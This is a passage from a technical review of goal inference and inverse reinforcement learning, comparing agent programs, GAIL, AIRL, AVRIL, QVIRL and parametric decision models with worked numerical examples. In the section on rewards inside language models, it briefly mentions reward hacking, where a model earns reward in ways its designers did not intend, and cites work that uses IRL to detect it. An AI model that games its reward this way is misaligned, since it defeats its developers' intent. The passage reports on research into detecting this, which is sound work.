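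Goals are harder for language models to infer from observed actions in a planning problem than from a story. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) quotes models' answers to problems like Block Words. In one, the agent's first move is to stack block O on block R, and the model's answer assigns every goal the same likelihood on the grounds that there is no distinctive evidence. A planner would rate a goal that requires O on R as more likely than one that requires undoing the move.

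In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (November 2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues use trajectories without a language model. They train a neural network on simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network first predicts the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses only those predictions and the current path to predict the destination. An analyst can therefore mark a cafe as closed in the pedestrian's inferred beliefs and see how the predicted destination changes. Doering and colleagues argue that prompting a language model for a destination gives the analyst no such state to edit.

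They do not test a language model, so their results do not show which approach is more accurate. They use a hand-written Bayesian planner as an approximate upper bound on performance because it assumes nearly the same short paths that the simulator generates. They also trained their network on the simulated pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which nobody can record for real pedestrians.

The models in the other comparisons, from GPT-4 to Qwen3-32B, are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. These older results support explicit inference for weaker models and long sequences of actions, but do not show how much it would improve the best current models.

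### Detecting errors in a generated model

When a language model supplies part of the program, the observer can make mistakes that a careful programmer would have caught. A posterior always adds up to one, so it can look confident whether or not the program behind it is right. A more useful figure is the total that Bayes' rule divides by:

P(actions | program) = Σ_g P(g) · P(actions | g, program)

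This is the probability that the program gave to the observed actions before it saw them.

Suppose a game show has two equally likely goals, a gold trophy behind a green door and a bronze trophy behind a red one. A red key and a green key are equally close to Alice, and each opens only doors of the other colour. Alice picks up the red key, so she probably wants gold. If the translation into code reverses the rule, the posterior favours bronze. The code still runs, and it assigns the same total probability to her choice of key as the correct program does, because in each program one of the two goals requires the red key. Neither the posterior nor the total probability reveals the error. If Alice then opens the green door with the red key, the faulty program gives that action zero probability under both goals, so the observer knows something is wrong.

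An observer with several candidate programs could weight each by the total probability it assigns to the observed behaviour, as ROTE does with its scripts. NIPE and LIRAS use one program for each scene and reject programs that fail to run. This check does not detect a program that runs but has the wrong rules.

A missing hypothesis can make the observer more confident. If the observer had never considered the bronze trophy in the earlier example, Alice's four steps south would give silver a probability of 0.999. The last step is a warning sign, because it had a probability of only 0.09 under the silver hypothesis, after three steps of 0.71 each. An observer can look for such drops and ask the language model for new hypotheses. But any long record has a low total probability, so the observer has to compare that total with the totals for records simulated from the same program.

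Poorly calibrated likelihoods are harder to detect. An error that multiplies an action's probability by the same factor under every goal cancels out of the posterior, but an error that differs between goals accumulates with each action. Suppose two goals have equal priors, and each of ten observed actions has a true probability of 0.7 under the first goal and 0.6 under the second. If the language model reports 0.9 and 0.6, the posterior for the first goal is 0.98 instead of 0.82. The total probability of the actions also rises, so they look better explained than they are.

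Tests on agents with known goals could expose overconfidence, because about 98 per cent of the answers given a probability of 0.98 should be right. The studies above mostly report accuracy or correlation, and a method can score well on both while being far too confident. Some methods do not estimate the probability of an action. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to predict what a person would do under each goal and to rate how compatible the person's real actions are with that prediction, then uses the rating in place of the likelihood.

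A language model may also leave out something the agent could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model to generate the alternative actions, since an action is informative only when compared with its alternatives. Suppose a man carries a sofa home by himself although his neighbour owns a van. If the alternatives include asking the neighbour, his choice suggests that he would find it awkward to ask. If they don't, it shows only that he wanted the sofa. Leaving out an alternative also shrinks the softmax denominator, which raises the probability of what he did, so the incomplete model appears to explain his action better.

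## Comparison with neural inverse reinforcement learning, 2016–2026

An agent program needs a formal description of the environment, even when a language model writes it. Most machine-learning researchers avoided this requirement by training neural networks on demonstrations, using trial and error instead of a planner. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) list navigation in Google Maps and cars in heavy traffic among the uses of neural and other large-scale IRL. They add that such systems generally return a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty.

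### Imitation as a contest between two networks

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether an algorithm needs to infer a reward to copy an expert. Many earlier methods solved a reinforcement learning problem for every reward they considered, and the reward they found still did not specify how the learner should act. Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward is unrestricted, maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy that chooses each action in each state as often as the expert does.

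Their method, known as GAIL, aims for that match directly. One network is the learner's policy. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert and not the learner. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains on these records and the expert's demonstrations.
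3. The policy earns more reward for actions that look like the expert's to the discriminator, and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose the expert is the woman at the donut shop, who walks on with probability 0.86, and the learner walks on half the time. If both reach the door equally often, the best discriminator scores walking on at 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.50), or 0.63, and going in at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.50), or 0.22. The learner therefore starts to walk on more often. Once it walks on with probability 0.86, both scores are 0.5 and the discriminator can't distinguish it from the expert.

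The learner doesn't need a hand-written planner, because it finds good actions by trying them in the environment. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much of this interaction as it took to train the expert from the true reward, but few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while a network trained only to predict the expert's actions never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance. That simpler method did better than GAIL on a task with a robot arm.

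### When a reward can be recovered

GAIL's discriminator ends up with a score of 0.5 everywhere, so it contains no reward that another agent could use. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed its form so that a reward remains. In their method, AIRL, the discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π is the learner's policy and f is a network. Once the learner matches the expert, D can equal 0.5 only if f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For the woman at the door, f is −0.15 for walking on and −1.95 for going in. The difference of 1.8 is exactly the difference between her expected utilities of 2.8 and 1.

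This f explains her choice but attaches the reward to the wrong thing. It rewards the step past the donut shop, when what she values is the cafe. If the cafe moved to her side of the shop, an agent trained on f would still have a reason to walk past the shop. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward and depends only on the state. The network h is a potential of the kind that leaves behaviour unchanged, and it accounts for the part of f that comes from planning in this particular environment. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant.

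The proof also requires the environment to link its states in a certain way. Suppose an agent has to move one square at each step on a grid coloured like a chessboard. It always alternates between black and white, so adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from every white one doesn't change how it ranks routes of equal length. With this change, an agent that could stand still would stop on a black square. The constant can matter too, if an episode ends when the agent arrives. Adding 0.2 to every step of the walk to the cafe would turn the penalty for each step into a reward, so the agent would gain by wandering about.

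In the main test of transfer, Fu and colleagues used AIRL to learn a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, which had worked well on the intact robot, scored −58.8. The robot trained on the AIRL reward learned to move differently, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs.

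Restricting the reward to states made AIRL worse at imitating the expert. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the expert scored 1,811, while AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. An engineer therefore has to decide in advance whether the reward must work in other environments.

### Neural posteriors over rewards

Adversarial methods return a single answer and require practice, which is impossible when the expert is a doctor and mistakes would harm patients. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called AVRIL that learns a distribution over rewards from records alone. One network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation. A second gives Q-values, the expected future reward of each action. Training maximises a sum over the recorded steps:

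log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

The first term is the softmax likelihood of the recorded action. The second keeps the reward distribution q close to the prior. The third encourages the two networks to agree on the reward, since the Q-values imply a reward equal to the current Q-value minus the discounted Q-value of the next step. The networks train once, whereas MCMC would need a new reinforcement learning run for every proposed reward.

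Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on intensive-care records, where it predicted whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. All seven methods compared scored between 0.904 and 0.920 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they predicted the doctors' actions about equally well. The learned reward for ventilation rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which is medically sensible, but such records contain no true reward to check it against.

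In a small grid world, AVRIL was most uncertain about the reward in places the expert seldom visited. It does not fully capture another source of uncertainty, which is that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. For example, adding 3 to all of a softmax agent's Q-values in one state does not change its choices, but it raises the implied reward for actions in that state by 3 and, with γ = 0.9, lowers the reward by 2.7 for any move into that state. A full posterior includes both reward functions, weighted by the prior. Bajgar and colleagues explain that AVRIL's reward distribution is too narrow because it keeps only one set of Q-values.

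Their own method, QVIRL, learns a joint normal distribution over the Q-values, including how they vary together. It then gets the rewards from the equation

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem, whereas recovering rewards from Q-values takes one subtraction. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal variable.

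Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8-by-8 grid worlds, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. They used an MCMC method as the reference. In the last column, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

| Method | True reward within the 90% interval | Expert's action probability within the 90% interval | Score of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
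| MCMC | 89% | 91% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | −22 |

AVRIL performed poorly even though the researchers had tuned λ for it on separate grids. A more cautious policy, which maximised the average return in the worst tenth of cases, raised AVRIL's score to 37.

Good intervals also help an observer decide which demonstrations to request next. When the algorithms could choose the starting points of up to 30 further demonstrations, QVIRL improved almost as fast as MCMC, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten.

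QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw screen images and 20 recorded games. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method without a posterior, scored 20.0 and 740, and direct copying scored 19.1 and 597. Bajgar and colleagues checked the intervals only in the grid worlds, where MCMC could provide a reference. They recommend adding data from outside the expert's trajectories, because the network's uncertainty is trained only where it has examples.

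Even an accurate 90 per cent interval is conditional on the agent model. The simulated experts in the grid worlds chose by softmax, as QVIRL assumes. If a real expert is short-sighted or mistaken about the map, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong reward. A large share of the IRL algorithms reviewed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) have the same limitation because they also rely on softmax choice.

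### Fitting the parameters of a decision model

Two other approaches model the agent's errors explicitly without using a general probabilistic language. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, wanted to explain animals that act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the world. In their test task, a firefly blinks briefly on a virtual plain, and the animal has to stop close to where the firefly appeared, judging its own speed from the texture moving past. An animal that overestimates its speed by 20 per cent will stop after 8.3 metres when the firefly was 10 metres away, although it wants the reward as much as any other animal.

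Inverse rational control separates the true parameters of the task from those the animal assumes. It works in two stages:

1. A neural network learns to perform the task for every combination of parameters within a range. The parameters, which include rewards, noise and assumed speed, are inputs to the network.
2. For a recorded animal, the algorithm samples what the animal might have sensed at each moment, then adjusts the assumed parameters to make its recorded actions more probable. It repeats this until the parameters settle.

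The computationally intensive training happens once, after which researchers can fit the model to many animals. Unlike in amortised inference, the network learns to plan, and researchers still run inference separately for each animal.

With 500 trajectories of 5 to 15 steps, the method closely recovered the parameters of a simulated agent. Because that agent belonged to the family of models the network had learned, the test shows that the fitting works but does not show that animals behave as the model assumes. The method also returns only the best-fitting parameters, so a user could not tell whether a higher assumed speed and a higher cost of effort explained the early stops equally well.

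In inverse decision modelling, the observer fixes some parts of the decision model as a standard and infers the rest. Jarrett and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated doctor who can keep testing a patient or make a diagnosis. Each test is right 70 per cent of the time, and the doctor's reward is −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one. If half of all patients are ill, illness is 84 per cent probable after two positive tests and 93 per cent after three, and a doctor without biases waits for the third before making a diagnosis.

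Two biased doctors stop after the second test. One overrates the tests, while the other interprets them correctly but requires less evidence. A doctor who thought the tests were 78 per cent accurate, for example, would be 93 per cent sure after two. Jarrett and colleagues first applied ordinary Bayesian IRL, which explains behaviour only by rewards. They estimated that the first doctor treats a wrong diagnosis as 2.70 times as bad as a correct one is good, and the second as 2.60 times, with errors of about 0.3. The true ratio for both was 3.6. The method therefore made both doctors appear to care less about mistakes than they did, and it could not distinguish between them.

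When Jarrett and colleagues instead fixed the rewards and inferred the biases by MCMC, the posterior separated the two doctors. This took 1,000 simulated trajectories and required the observer to know what the doctors should value.

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, to see how doctors decide when to order a brain scan. The inferred optimism parameter, for which higher values mean less optimism, was 3.86 over all patients, 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They conclude that doctors are less optimistic about patients at higher risk. But behaviour depends on the reciprocal of this parameter, which is 0.26 overall and below 0.002 in all three groups. The three groups are therefore practically indistinguishable, and all are close to neutral. The result also depends on the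 rewards the researchers chose for the doctors.

### Rewards inside language models

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models. Developers train many of these models with a reward learned from human feedback. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) identifies the opacity of that reward as a safety problem and presents IRL as a way to examine such rewards by reconstructing the objectives implicit in behaviour. *IR³* (2026) uses IRL to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the wider use of IRL in the later stages of training.

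If a model's weights are available, an observer can compute the probability of any answer to any question before and after training, which no observer of people can do. Suppose the training maximised reward with a penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the original model. The optimal trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward). If training raised the probability of a polite answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowered that of a blunt one from 0.2 to 0.1, the polite answer's reward was higher by log(2) − log(0.5), or about 1.4. This calculation holds only if training reached its optimum, and it does not show whether the reward was for politeness or for another difference between the answers, such as length.

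### Choosing a method

The table compares these families with agent programs. "Parametric models" are inverse rational control and inverse decision modelling.

| | Agent programs | Adversarial methods | Neural Bayesian IRL | Parametric models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be specified | Planner, possible goals and biases, priors, rules of the environment | Network design, and an environment to practise in | Network design, prior on rewards, α | A decision model with a few unknown parameters, and a model of the task |
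| Data needed | Sometimes a single trajectory | A few to dozens of demonstrations, plus extensive practice | 5 short walks in a grid world, 20 games for Atari | 500 to 1,000 trajectories in simulations |
| Cost of each inference | Planning for each hypothesis, unless stored results apply | A full training run for each expert | One training run for each set of demonstrations | A quick fit after one long training run, or planning for each proposal |
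| Form of the answer | Posterior over goals, beliefs and biases | A policy, and with AIRL one reward function | Approximate posterior over rewards | Best-fitting parameters, or a posterior over them |
| Systematic error | Explicit hypotheses | Copied, or explained as reward | Explained as reward or noise | Explicit parameters |
| Size of environment reached | Up to about 10³⁰ states, if a few rules describe them | Simulated robots with many joints | Atari screens, hospital records | Continuous navigation to one target, diseases with two or three stages |
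| Transfer to new settings | Edit the rules and plan again | Poor for a copied policy, better for a state-only reward | Possible with the learned reward, but uncertain away from the data | Plan again, if the person's biases stay the same |

For an agent program, the size of the environment matters less than whether someone can describe it. A short list of rules describes the attack-planning problem, which has 10³⁰ states, but there is no obvious list for a single street scene.

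Suppose a hospital has a floor plan and records of five trips by a porter who fetches supplies. On one trip he walks to a storeroom, finds it locked and goes to another further away. The hospital wants to know whether he dislikes the nearer rooms or had not heard about the lock. An agent program takes its rules from the floor plan and treats his belief about the door as one of the unknowns. Ten possible destinations, three planning budgets and two possible beliefs give 60 hypotheses, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all.

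GAIL could be trained in a simulated copy of the floor plan, but a perfect imitation would include the walk to the locked door on about one trip in five, even after the hospital had put up a sign. QVIRL can work with this little data, since 25 recorded steps were enough in the grid worlds, but it would have to explain the detour as a liking for the locked room or as noise. The agent program suits this case best if its hypotheses include the real reason. If the porter went that way to talk to a colleague, all 60 hypotheses would be wrong, and the program would still choose among them with confidence.

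Now suppose a company has a million video frames from delivery robots that people steer by remote control through unmapped streets. At 30 frames a second, that is about nine hours of driving. To write an agent program, someone would have to turn every kerb, bicycle and pedestrian into states and rules. A neural network can learn from the images directly, so the choice is among the neural methods:

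- If the company has a realistic simulator and wants robots that drive like its operators, GAIL is suitable.
- If it plans to use the same preferences in a robot with a different body, AIRL with a state-only reward is the better choice.
- If the robots cannot practise, or the company wants to know where the operators' preferences are still unclear, QVIRL fits best.

All three need the steering commands as well as the video, because they learn from pairs of states and actions. With video alone, the company would first have to estimate the commands from the changes between frames. In nine hours of driving, a robot may have had to give way to a wheelchair only a few times, so even a million frames can contain very little evidence about the preference that matters.

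The company might later ask why one operator stopped at an empty crossing. A neural reward could show that stopping there scored well, but not whether the operator thought someone was about to step out. For that single event, a vision model could extract the positions of people and vehicles and pass them to an agent program, much as LIRAS does with pictures of mazes.
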